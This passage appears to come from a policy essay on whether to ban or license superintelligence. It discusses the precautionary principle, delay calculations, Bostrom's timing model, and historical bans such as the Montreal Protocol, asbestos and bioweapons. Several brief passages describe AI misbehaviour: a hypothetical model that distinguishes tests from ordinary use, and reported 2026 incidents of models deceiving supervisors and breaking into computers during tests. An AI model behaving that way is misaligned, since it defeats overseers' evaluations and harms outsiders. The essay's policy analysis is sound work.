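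Others would restrict the research itself. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes a treaty that would do so, partly to gain time to work out how to develop AI safely. Work on assistance games could continue under most versions of a ban, because researchers can study the mathematics and build small examples without approaching superintelligence. This makes Russell's approach a partial answer to Ball, but someone would eventually have to show that the proof still held for a very powerful system acting in the real world.

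### The differences that remain

A strict standard and a conditional prohibition can exclude the same systems today but have different effects later. The table compares a typical licensing standard with a law based on the Statement.

| | Strict standard | Conditional prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Usually before a company uses or sells the system | Before anyone develops it |
| Research | Allowed, perhaps only in secure laboratories | Forbidden if it involves building the system, unless the law makes an exception |
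| Who can lift it | The regulator, for one system at a time | Probably legislators, for the whole technology |
| Public consent | Not required for each approval | Required |
| If proof never comes | An unapproved system may sit in the laboratory indefinitely | Nobody may build the system |

Lawmakers can combine features of licensing and prohibition. The charter system in the Sanders–Casar bill, for example, would cover development as well as release, so it would apply as early as a prohibition does.

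### One model under both rules

Suppose a company plans a general-purpose model called Juniper, which it expects to outperform experts at almost all desk work.

Under the strict standard, the company may train Juniper in a secure laboratory. Before using it for anything else, the company must show with 95% confidence that Juniper crosses a red line in fewer than one in a million tasks. That takes about three million trials with no crossings. If each trial lasts an hour and the company runs 10,000 copies at once, it can finish in under two weeks. Juniper passes every trial, but inspectors discover that it can usually distinguish tests from ordinary use. They decide that the results are weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use, and the regulator refuses a licence.

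The company then applies to sell a narrower system, in which Juniper has no internet access and can only write mathematical proofs for a separate program to check. The regulator approves this version. Mathematicians get a useful tool, but the full model stays in the laboratory, where a thief might steal its weights.

Under the conditional prohibition, the argument starts before training. The company says Juniper will still be worse than people at some tasks and so will not be superintelligent. Officials disagree, and the company drops the project. There are no weights to steal and no tests that could go wrong. But nobody gets the proof-writing tool unless somebody builds it separately, and nobody learns that a model like Juniper can recognise tests.

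Five years later, a rival develops a superintelligent design and proves it safe. Under the standard, the rival gets a licence for its own system, Juniper stays locked up, and the public may have no direct say. Under the prohibition, scientists have to agree about the proof, and then the public has to accept the technology. If half of voters approve, legislators may spend years arguing about whether that counts as strong support.

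If legislators lift the prohibition and put nothing in its place, the first company can train Juniper using its old, unproven design. They would therefore need a strict standard ready on the day the ban ended. Read literally, the Statement's first condition already requires something like this, because scientists could hardly agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely if the law allowed anyone to build it unsafely.

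If no proof ever comes, the first company has a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that it cannot use. It will probably keep asking the regulator to accept weaker evidence, and a regulator can often change a technical rule without a new law. A prohibition would be harder to weaken because legislators would have to vote in public to lift it. The Sanders–Casar bill goes further. Sanders and Casar say its department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that had been built. A licensing law could also order a company to delete a model after the regulator had repeatedly refused to license it. Deletion would remove the risk of theft, but nobody could then study why the model had failed.

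## The precautionary argument for a ban and the objections to it

Most supporters of a ban argue that superintelligence might cause a disaster that nobody could undo, and that governments should therefore act before the evidence is complete. West Germany based its environmental policy on similar reasoning in the 1970s, and lawyers now call the idea the precautionary principle. The principle has several versions, which lead to different conclusions about AI.

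### A weak principle and a strong one

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify "postponing cost-effective measures" to prevent it. Applied to AI, this would stop a company from resisting a safety test merely because scientists still disagree about loss of control. But the principle covers only cost-effective measures, so anyone proposing a ban would still have to show that it is cost-effective.

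The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting and published the participants' statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants wanted precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, not only serious or irreversible ones, and did not require the precautions to be cost-effective. They also put the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

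Some environmentalists have gone further. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a Senate hearing on cloning that governments should prevent risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". The Statement on Superintelligence proposes a similar rule, but would require consensus rather than proof.

### The argument for a ban

The precautionary case for banning superintelligence has four premises:

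1. Superintelligence could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse, such as human extinction.
2. The probability of this is not negligible, and nobody can estimate it well.
3. A ban would reduce the probability.
4. The cost of the ban is tolerable.

The conclusion that governments should ban superintelligence does not quite follow, because a less restrictive measure might reduce the risk just as much. The argument needs a fifth premise, that no such measure exists, which supporters of a ban often leave out.

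The first premise is the easiest to accept, since it requires only that a catastrophe could happen. The second combines two claims. According to Hopster, a philosopher who studies decisions about climate change, scholars of precaution agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. The break-ins of 2026 help AI meet this test because they show that models can act against outsiders without anyone asking them to, but we cannot infer from them how likely extinction is.

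The claim that nobody can estimate the probability also looks right, given how far apart Max Tegmark and Dean Ball were. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when people can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites AI as a possible example in *‘We simply do not know’*.

Uncertainty of this kind weakens ordinary cost–benefit analysis. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) argued that economists could not reliably calculate the costs of climate change because society would change unpredictably over the period they had to cover. But the same uncertainty makes the third premise harder to support, because without an estimate of the risk of superintelligence, nobody can say with much confidence how far a ban would reduce it.

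### Risks on every side

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak version as a truism, though a useful one when companies demand certainty before they agree to regulation. He rejects the strong version because it "leads in no direction at all". In the cases that matter, every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids all of them. A regulator who keeps a new medicine off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. Closing nuclear plants avoids meltdowns, but researchers have linked Germany's closures to deaths from air pollution.

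Nobody can prove that a ban on superintelligence would be safe either. It might deprive sick people of cures, move research into secret military programmes, or start a war between a country that enforces it and one that refuses. If the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes something risky, it falls on supporters of the ban as well as on AI companies.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this for psychological reasons. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so they may worry more about the lives AI could take than about those it could save. They may also focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. Such habits probably influence the debate, but not always in favour of a ban. People also tend to underrate dangers they cannot easily picture, such as an AI system taking control of a country, which nobody has seen.

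The objection works against the strong principle as a rule for making decisions, but it doesn't show that a ban would be a mistake, because one option can be much more dangerous than another even if both carry some risk. Sunstein later allowed in *Averting Catastrophe* that officials may need to focus on the worst case when they lack important information and the worst case is terrible enough.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

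An official who follows the maximin rule chooses the option whose worst possible result is the least bad. Applying the rule to every decision would make ordinary life impossible. It would forbid crossing a road, for example, because that might kill you and staying at home usually won't.

Gardiner therefore proposed using maximin only under certain conditions. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, lists four, and a ban on superintelligence meets them only in part:

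- **Nobody knows anything about the probabilities.** This is roughly true of superintelligence, although experiments and incidents provide some evidence.
- **The precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe.** A ban is not, because a secret project might build superintelligence anyway.
- **The precaution costs very little.** This might be true of a pause of a few months, but a permanent ban could cost a great deal if superintelligence would have cured major diseases.
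- **Every alternative could end in catastrophe.** This is true of building superintelligence without rules, and also of a strict safety standard if a dangerous system could pass the tests.

The second condition is the most problematic. If a secret project could succeed, the worst case is extinction with or without a ban. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer the ban, even if the ban would make extinction far less likely, so supporters need to argue about probabilities after all.

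Steel objects instead that Gardiner's rule gives little help with hard cases, in which the precaution is expensive or may fail. When all four conditions hold, the decision is easy and most other sensible rules recommend the same precaution. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and uses examples from navigation to question whether any single rule can capture what careful people do.

### Proportionality

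Steel's own solution is to require precautions to be proportionate, which he defines by two tests.

The first is consistency, which means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Take the version "if an activity might cause irreversible harm, ban it". A worldwide ban on superintelligence might also cause irreversible harm, for instance if governments enforced it by bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country, so this version recommends against the ban it was meant to support. Steel mentions preventive war as a precaution that the principle could not justify if it failed this test.

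Supporters of a ban could try to keep the precautionary principle from ruling out the ban itself by requiring more evidence of harm. Under this stricter standard, governments should ban an activity if there is a credible account of how it could kill most people and some experimental evidence for that account. Developing superintelligence arguably meets the standard, because current models have deceived their supervisors and broken into computers. An American law enforced by fines and inspections probably doesn't. A treaty that allowed military attacks on other countries might well meet it, so the treaty is harder to defend on precautionary grounds than a domestic ban, even though it would probably prevent more development.

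The second test is efficiency: among the precautions that pass the first test, governments should prefer the less burdensome. This supplies the missing fifth premise, because supporters of a ban have to show that less burdensome measures would not give similar protection. A ban on all general-purpose AI would fail this test if a ban on superintelligence gave similar protection, and a ban on superintelligence would fail it if licensing were similarly protective.

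### Keeping the choice open

A better argument for waiting comes from economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to develop a wild area that people cannot restore. They showed that if we expect to learn more, an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage, because it stops us from acting on what we learn. This is true even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

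Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of producing a benefit worth 100 units and a 20% chance of causing a loss of 300. Building it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, so it looks like a reasonable gamble. Now suppose waiting five years for more research would forgo 10 units of benefit but reveal which outcome to expect. We would then build it only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70. Waiting is therefore much better than building now, even though building now is better than never building.

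The result depends on learning something while we wait. If we learned nothing from five years of research, we would face the same gamble and would have lost 10 units by waiting. So if Ball is right that safety research requires building much of the system, a ban could destroy most of the value of waiting.

The precautionary argument also supports a temporary or conditional ban much better than a permanent one, because researchers have little reason to look for evidence that would justify lifting a permanent ban. Waiting also causes irreversible harm, since people who die during the delay cannot benefit from later cures.

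### When a delay is worth it

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. A delay is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × Δp × L > B

where:

- Δp is how much the delay would reduce the probability of catastrophe if everyone stopped.
- q is the share of that reduction lost because development moves elsewhere.
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens.
- B is the expected benefits forgone during the delay.

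Suppose governments are considering a ten-year ban. They think safety research during those years would reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, so Δp is 0.05. About 8 billion people are alive, so the reduction would save an expected 400 million lives. If other countries continue developing AI and this halves the reduction, the expected number falls to 200 million.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 620 million in ten years. Suppose that superintelligence built now would have prevented 150 million of these deaths on average, after allowing for the chance that it goes wrong. The delay then saves slightly more lives than it loses. The table changes one assumption at a time.

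| Assumption | Lives saved by the delay, on average | Lives lost by the delay, on average | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200 million | 150 million | Yes |
| Other countries do most of the work anyway (q = 0.8) | 80 million | 150 million | No |
| Safety research achieves little (Δp = 0.01) | 40 million | 150 million | No |
| Superintelligence would have prevented nearly all deaths | 200 million | 550 million | No |
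| Medical AI that stays legal would provide most of the cures | 200 million | 30 million | Yes |
| Future people count too (L = 80 billion) | 2 billion | 150 million | Yes |

In the starting case, the delay is worthwhile as long as q is below about 0.63. An American ban that began before China had agreed to anything would have a higher q than a treaty signed by both countries. If development moves to people more careless than those who stopped, q can exceed 1, and the delay then makes catastrophe more likely.

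The inequality depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk, not on the current level of risk, which people argue about constantly. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that no research will change this, has no reason to wait ten years before building it. That person should either build it now or support a permanent ban.

The largest change in the table comes from counting future people. If extinction also prevents billions of later lives, even a small reduction in risk can outweigh a long delay. Economists often avoid this conclusion by discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the later they arrive. In Gardiner's example, a discount rate of 5% a year makes the loss of every building and plot of land in Denmark in 500 years, worth about $238 billion, matter as much as losing $6 today.

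If we count only people alive now, the answer depends mostly on Δp, q and how many deaths superintelligence would prevent. We have no good measurement of any of these.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case that delay would do too much harm. He compares AI development to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better analogy than the Russian roulette that critics often invoke. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will eventually do so.

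Bostrom first compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and most diseases, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Building it increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

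which is true for any x below about 97%. The medical assumption does most of the work. If successful superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit on x would fall to 33%.

Governments can also wait, so *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then calculates how long they should wait while safety research reduces the risk. Some of Bostrom's results are below.

| Chance of catastrophe now | Yearly fall in that chance, as a share of its level | Best delay, without discounting | Best delay, discounting by 3% a year |
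|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | No fall | None | Never build |

Discounting lengthens the delay here because most of the promised years of life are centuries away. In the last row, discounting changes the answer from building at once to never building, even though the technology is the same.

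The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which gives the right average lifespan if the rate never changes. The actual rate, from Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, is about one in 130, because most people alive today are fairly young. In the second row of the table, the first year of waiting reduces the risk by two percentage points. Under Bostrom's assumption, about 2% of people would die during that year who would have survived a launch, so further delay soon stops being worthwhile. At the actual death rate, the figure is about 0.6%. If we use that rate, let it rise slowly as the population ages, and leave the rest of the undiscounted model unchanged, the best delay increases from eight months to roughly ten years.

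Bostrom also considers a more realistic case in which safety research speeds up once developers have a system ready to deploy, because they can then study the system itself. In that case, the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years. This plan assumes that the danger begins at deployment, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive today, and Bostrom acknowledges that this leaves out important considerations. In earlier work that included future generations, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. One reader objected that existing people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The reply accepted that people have these preferences but noted that they also want their parents to live.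 In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and "abhorrent" in present circumstances. This is a little unfair, because Bostrom's paper recommends waiting more than nine years in some cases and warns that it does not by itself justify any policy.

Even so, Bostrom is right that the harm from delay should count. Waiting ten years for a safer system poses little personal risk to a healthy 20-year-old but a serious risk to many 80-year-olds. People who are poor or seriously ill may also have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Governments could reduce this conflict between groups by exempting narrower medical AI from a ban. Bostrom's model supports an exemption, because better medicine in the meantime makes a longer wait worthwhile.

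### Banning too early

*Law Proofing the Future* argues against acting yet for a different reason, which is that lawmakers have repeatedly greeted new technologies with wonder, then fear, then restrictions. The Catholic Church first praised the printing press as a "divine art" and later worried that it would undermine the Church's authority. Novels, comic books, radio and video games caused similar alarm.

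Early laws can also protect the companies they were meant to restrain. When Mississippi required social media platforms to check their users' ages, the small network Bluesky withdrew from the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Rules also become hard to change, because updating them takes so many procedures that agencies avoid it. This would be a serious problem for a fixed computation threshold for AI.

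These are good reasons to be careful about detailed rules for ordinary AI products, but weaker reasons to oppose a ban on superintelligence. Comic books could not have killed everyone, so mistaken fears about them are little evidence about a technology that might. The history also leaves out cases where governments acted too late. Sunstein cites a collection of these that includes asbestos and sulphur dioxide. *Law Proofing the Future* would rely mainly on general laws against fraud and injury, which would come too late to prevent extinction.

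Bostrom lists ways even a well-meant pause could backfire. If it came too early and nothing bad happened, people might refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. A pause that exempted national security could shift work from companies to the armed forces, with less public oversight. If chips and algorithms kept improving while large training runs were illegal, developers could make a sudden and dangerous jump in capability when the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent because no politician wanted to take responsibility for ending it.

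Some of these problems have partial solutions. A law can bind the armed forces, restrict research on algorithms or set a date for review. But each solution has a drawback. Restricting research requires more surveillance, and a fixed end date could allow development to restart before anyone knew how to do it safely.

### Precaution without a ban

Sunstein describes four versions of the precautionary principle identified by the legal scholar Richard Stewart. Only one of them calls for prohibition.

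| Version | What it requires | How a government might apply it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty must not prevent regulation | Require safety tests although experts disagree about the danger |
| Margin of safety | Keep activity well below the level at which harm has appeared | If agents start to misbehave on tasks that last a day, limit them to an hour |
| Best available technology | Use the best known protection unless the activity poses no appreciable risk | Require the strongest known methods of isolation and monitoring |
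| Prohibitory | Forbid the activity unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk | Ban superintelligence until a developer can show this |

The first three versions would keep unsafe systems out of use while development continued. The fourth and strictest is a conditional prohibition, so none of Stewart's versions supports a permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar want. A permanent ban needs another justification, such as a belief that no proof of safety will ever be good enough or that superintelligence would be bad for people even if they could control it.

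Governments can also strengthen precautions as evidence accumulates. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, while stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence, controls. The European Commission's 2000 guidelines similarly require precautions to be proportionate and based on the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. For a danger like extinction, however, governments should prepare each stage before the previous one ends, because the strongest evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

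A strict standard has an advantage over a fixed delay because it can respond to test results. In another version of Bostrom's model, developers test a system repeatedly as they make it safer, launching it fairly soon if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. This usually produces better results than choosing a launch date in advance. But while the tests he assumes can usually distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% chance of catastrophe from a 20% chance. A government that would accept at most a one in 1,000 chance would need far better tests before it could safely replace a ban with a standard.

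## When governments have eliminated a hazardous technology instead of controlling it

Workplace safety officers would rather get rid of a danger than guard against it. The American institute for workplace safety research, in NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, ranks five kinds of protection by how well they generally work. A workshop that cleans metal parts with a toxic solvent might apply them like this:

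1. Elimination: buy parts that arrive clean, and stop using the solvent.
2. Substitution: clean the parts with soapy water.
3. Engineering controls: put the solvent bath under an extractor hood.
4. Administrative controls: limit each worker to an hour a day at the bath.
5. Personal protective equipment: give the workers respirators.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can take some encouragement from the hierarchy of controls, since a ban belongs on its first level, elimination. Isolation, monitoring and access rules, which would make up much of a safety standard for AI, belong on the third and fourth. An archived edition of the *Hierarchy of Controls* adds that elimination may be cheap and simple while a process is still being designed, but tends to be difficult once it is running. This suggests that a ban would be easier for superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, than for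 general-purpose models, which hundreds of millions of people already use.

But the hierarchy is about hazards, and a company can often eliminate a hazard and keep the technology. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, made this case in a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974. The lecture urged engineers to remove hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them (AIChE, 2012).

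The industry mostly ignored this advice until 1984, when methyl isocyanate leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* explains that the chemical was an intermediate, which the plant made at one stage, consumed at a later one, and stored in between only for convenience. If the plant had used it immediately, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of about a hundred tons from a tank. Within a year, many companies had reduced or eliminated such stocks while continuing to make their products.

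Engineers call this approach inherently safer design. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* lists four methods, which AI developers could copy.

| Method | In the chemical industry | A possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Use a toxic chemical as soon as the plant makes it | Give an agent only the passwords it needs for its current task |
| Substitute | Replace a flammable solvent with water | Read scans with a program that can do nothing else |
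| Moderate | Absorb nitroglycerine in an inert material, as Alfred Nobel did to make dynamite | Let a model propose actions but not carry them out |
| Simplify | Build a plant with fewer valves to leave open | Replace an agent with a short program that engineers can check |

These methods are limited because the dangerous property is sometimes also the useful one. The fuel a refinery makes, for example, has to burn. NSPE's *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer* therefore says that engineers can make a refinery safer but perhaps never inherently safe. If the remaining danger is too great, a government may have to consider giving up the product.

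### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were widely used in refrigerators and spray cans because they hardly react with anything, so they neither burn nor poison people. The same stability lets them last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and their chlorine destroys ozone. No filter or operating rule could make a spray can of CFCs safe for the ozone layer.

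Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned them in most spray cans four years later. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before they had conclusive evidence that CFCs had caused the hole and before manufacturers had substitutes ready for many uses.

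The original Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As substitutes appeared, governments tightened the limits, agreeing in 1990 to end production by 2000 and in 1992 to bring the date forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so staying out brought little advantage. Asthma inhalers remained exempt until companies had developed replacements.

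Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica. But many of the gases that replaced CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to amend the Protocol in 2016 to reduce those too.

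The Protocol also survived a serious violation. In 2018, American government scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. Air samples from South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists could detect the violation without first finding the factories, because CFC-11 spreads around the world and has no natural source. The extra emissions were only a few per cent of the 1980s peak, so they did limited harm before anyone noticed.

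### Asbestos

Asbestos resists heat and wear, but inhaling its fibres causes cancer. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a phase-out of nearly all asbestos products. Two years later the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the order in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

At the time, the Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. The court found that the agency had compared a ban with doing nothing and had not properly worked out what intermediate measures, such as warning labels or workplace limits, would achieve. It also criticised the EPA for neglecting the dangers of substitutes, for example in car brakes. For three of the products, the judges calculated that the ban would cost $200–300 million and save about seven lives over 13 years, or roughly $30–40 million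 per life.

Asbestos nearly disappeared from American industry anyway. Annual use fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes by the early 2020s. Lawsuits were a major reason. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) traces modern asbestos litigation to an insulation worker's case that the same court decided in 1973. This is fairly good evidence for Dean Ball's view that liability can restrain companies without a licensing regime. But the cancers typically appear decades after exposure, so liability came too late for many workers who had already inhaled the fibres.

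Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos American companies still imported. The EPA gave some chlorine producers up to 12 years to convert their plants. The Trump administration considered rewriting the rule but dropped the plan in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025).

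Chemical industry associations told the Fifth Circuit that the EPA's asbestos ban went too far, while a union and public health groups said it did not go far enough. ADAO (2026), an asbestos victims' organisation that took part in the case, quoted a government lawyer who told the judges that if the EPA couldn't ban asbestos, "it's unclear under what circumstances EPA could ever ban a chemical". On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge because none of the challengers had shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitled them to sue (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*).

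The ban therefore stands, but the court never decided whether the EPA had justified it. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reported that two months earlier, other judges of the same court had thrown out the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. An American AI regulator that banned a capability under a general power to control risks could expect similar lawsuits, and would be wise to show first why isolation, monitoring or licensing would not be enough. The Sanders–Casar bill would avoid part of this problem because Congress would impose the ban itself.

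### Germany's nuclear plants

Within months of the Fukushima meltdowns in March 2011, Germany permanently closed eight of its 17 reactors and decided to close the others by 2022. The last three shut down in April 2023. The decision followed mass protests, not the discovery of a new fault in German plants.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the ten reactors closed between 2011 and 2017 had stayed open. They used machine learning and hourly data on power plants, electricity demand, prices and weather to predict how much electricity each plant would produce every hour with and without the phase-out. The difference showed which plants had replaced the reactors. They then estimated the extra pollution from those plants and the deaths it caused.

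Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The economists put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year. These figures imply a value of about $7.6 million per life, and a lower value would reduce the estimated cost but not the number of deaths. Jarvis and colleagues' 2022 version lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, which shows how much such estimates depend on the method.

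Coal plants in Germany produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while the country's net exports of electricity rose from 3.5 to 33.5 terawatt-hours. Wind and solar power expanded rapidly over the same period and could have replaced coal if the reactors had stayed open. The economists count this lost opportunity as a harm of closing the reactors. A reasonable objection is that Germany could have closed its coal plants faster while it closed the reactors, so some of the deaths resulted from its coal policy.

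The phase-out also reduced the risk of a meltdown, but probably not by enough to justify the cost. The world's power reactors have averaged about one meltdown every 4,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten German reactors would have one meltdown every 400 years on average. For the avoided risk to be worth even €3 billion a year, a meltdown would have to cost 400 × €3 billion = €1.2 trillion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the whole Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen (about €175 billion).

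Even so, 81% of Germans supported the policy in a 2015 survey, according to *Out of phase*, emLab's summary of the research. A reactor accident is easier to imagine than scattered, anonymous deaths from air pollution. A ban on superintelligence could likewise be popular whether or not it made people safer, so officials would need to work out separately what people would use instead.

### Supersonic flight over land

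An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the agency objected to the boom, not to speed itself, but banned supersonic speed because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom and engineers could not reliably monitor or control boom levels.

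The FAA said in 1973 that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. It therefore allowed special test flights, partly so that manufacturers could demonstrate this. Engineers have since found ways to do it. One is to fly slightly faster than sound in suitable weather, when the atmosphere can bend the shock waves upwards before they reach the ground.

In June 2025 Donald Trump ordered the FAA to replace the 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land with a noise standard. The agency's proposal would let an aircraft exceed the speed of sound if the boom's pressure at the surface stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was nearly 2 pounds per square foot. Subject to the FAA's approval, an operator could use measurements, computer models or other methods to show that it met the limit. According to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return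 to the U.S. Soon* (2026), the proposal was published on 2 July and comments were due by 17 August. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* notes that Congress was also considering a bill on the subject. The FAA had not issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the ban still applies. Trump's order gives the agency until June 2027 to finish its noise standards.

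This ban worked much like a conditional prohibition with an exception for research. Manufacturers could legally build and fly test aircraft to learn how to meet the condition. Ball fears that AI developers could not learn this way under a ban. But the rule had no review date, and it has lasted 53 years. Supporters of a conditional ban on superintelligence should probably propose one with regular reviews and a clearer statement of what evidence would end it.

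### Biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which supplements it, also forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire them. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* records 189 member states by May 2025.

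The convention allows people to study and grow dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes. Its first article, which the National Academies reproduce, bans biological agents and toxins only "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government would struggle to justify keeping a ton. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* describes an American view that this covers items whose design shows that they could have no other use or were intended for delivering these agents. The ICRC comments that few items would meet those criteria.

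The same test would forbid very little in AI. A general-purpose model nearly always has a peaceful justification, and the number of copies someone has does not show what they intend, because a single copy can serve a hospital or an attacker. Drafters could use the test for narrower projects, such as training a model specifically to design pathogens.

The convention's greatest weakness is enforcement, because it created no inspectorate. Its members set up a group of experts in 1991 to study verification methods, as FAS recounts, but negotiations over an inspection agreement collapsed in 2001. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's original sponsors, secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth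 until 1992.

Most countries seem to have complied with the ban on germ weapons, perhaps partly because they were giving up little. Germ weapons are slow, unpredictable and dangerous to their owners, and the strongest military powers already had nuclear weapons. Governments would find it much harder to give up a technology that they expected to determine who leads the world, as Trump expects of superintelligence.

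### Conditions for success

These cases suggest that a government has good reason to eliminate a technology when three conditions hold. The harm must be inseparable from what makes the technology useful, since otherwise a safety standard could remove the harm and keep the benefit. People must have a substitute that is safer overall. And violations must be detectable before they do too much damage.

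| Case | Is the harm inseparable from the use? | Is there a safer substitute? | Can others detect violations? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, though many substitutes warm the climate | Yes, from air samples | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Asbestos in the US | Largely | Yes for most products, but only gradually for some | Usually, by testing products and checking imports | Use collapsed before the 2024 ban |
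| German reactors | Partly, because safety systems reduce the risk | Coal was worse, while wind and solar were still growing | Yes | Closures succeeded, but air pollution killed more people |
| Supersonic flight over land | It was in 1973, but no longer is at some speeds | Yes, slower aircraft | Yes | The ban held, and the FAA now plans to replace it |
| Biological weapons | Yes for weapons, no for biology | Armies had other weapons | Often not | Wide compliance, with a huge secret violation |

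Five cases are too few to prove a rule, especially one drawn from those cases. Two others fit it reasonably well. Countries eliminated leaded petrol for cars once refiners had other additives, cars had engines that didn't need lead, and inspectors could test the fuel. The United States banned alcoholic drinks in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. Drinkers wanted the intoxication that caused much of the harm, few accepted a substitute, and stills were easy to hide. But these are famous examples, and less famous bans may have succeeded or failed for other reasons.

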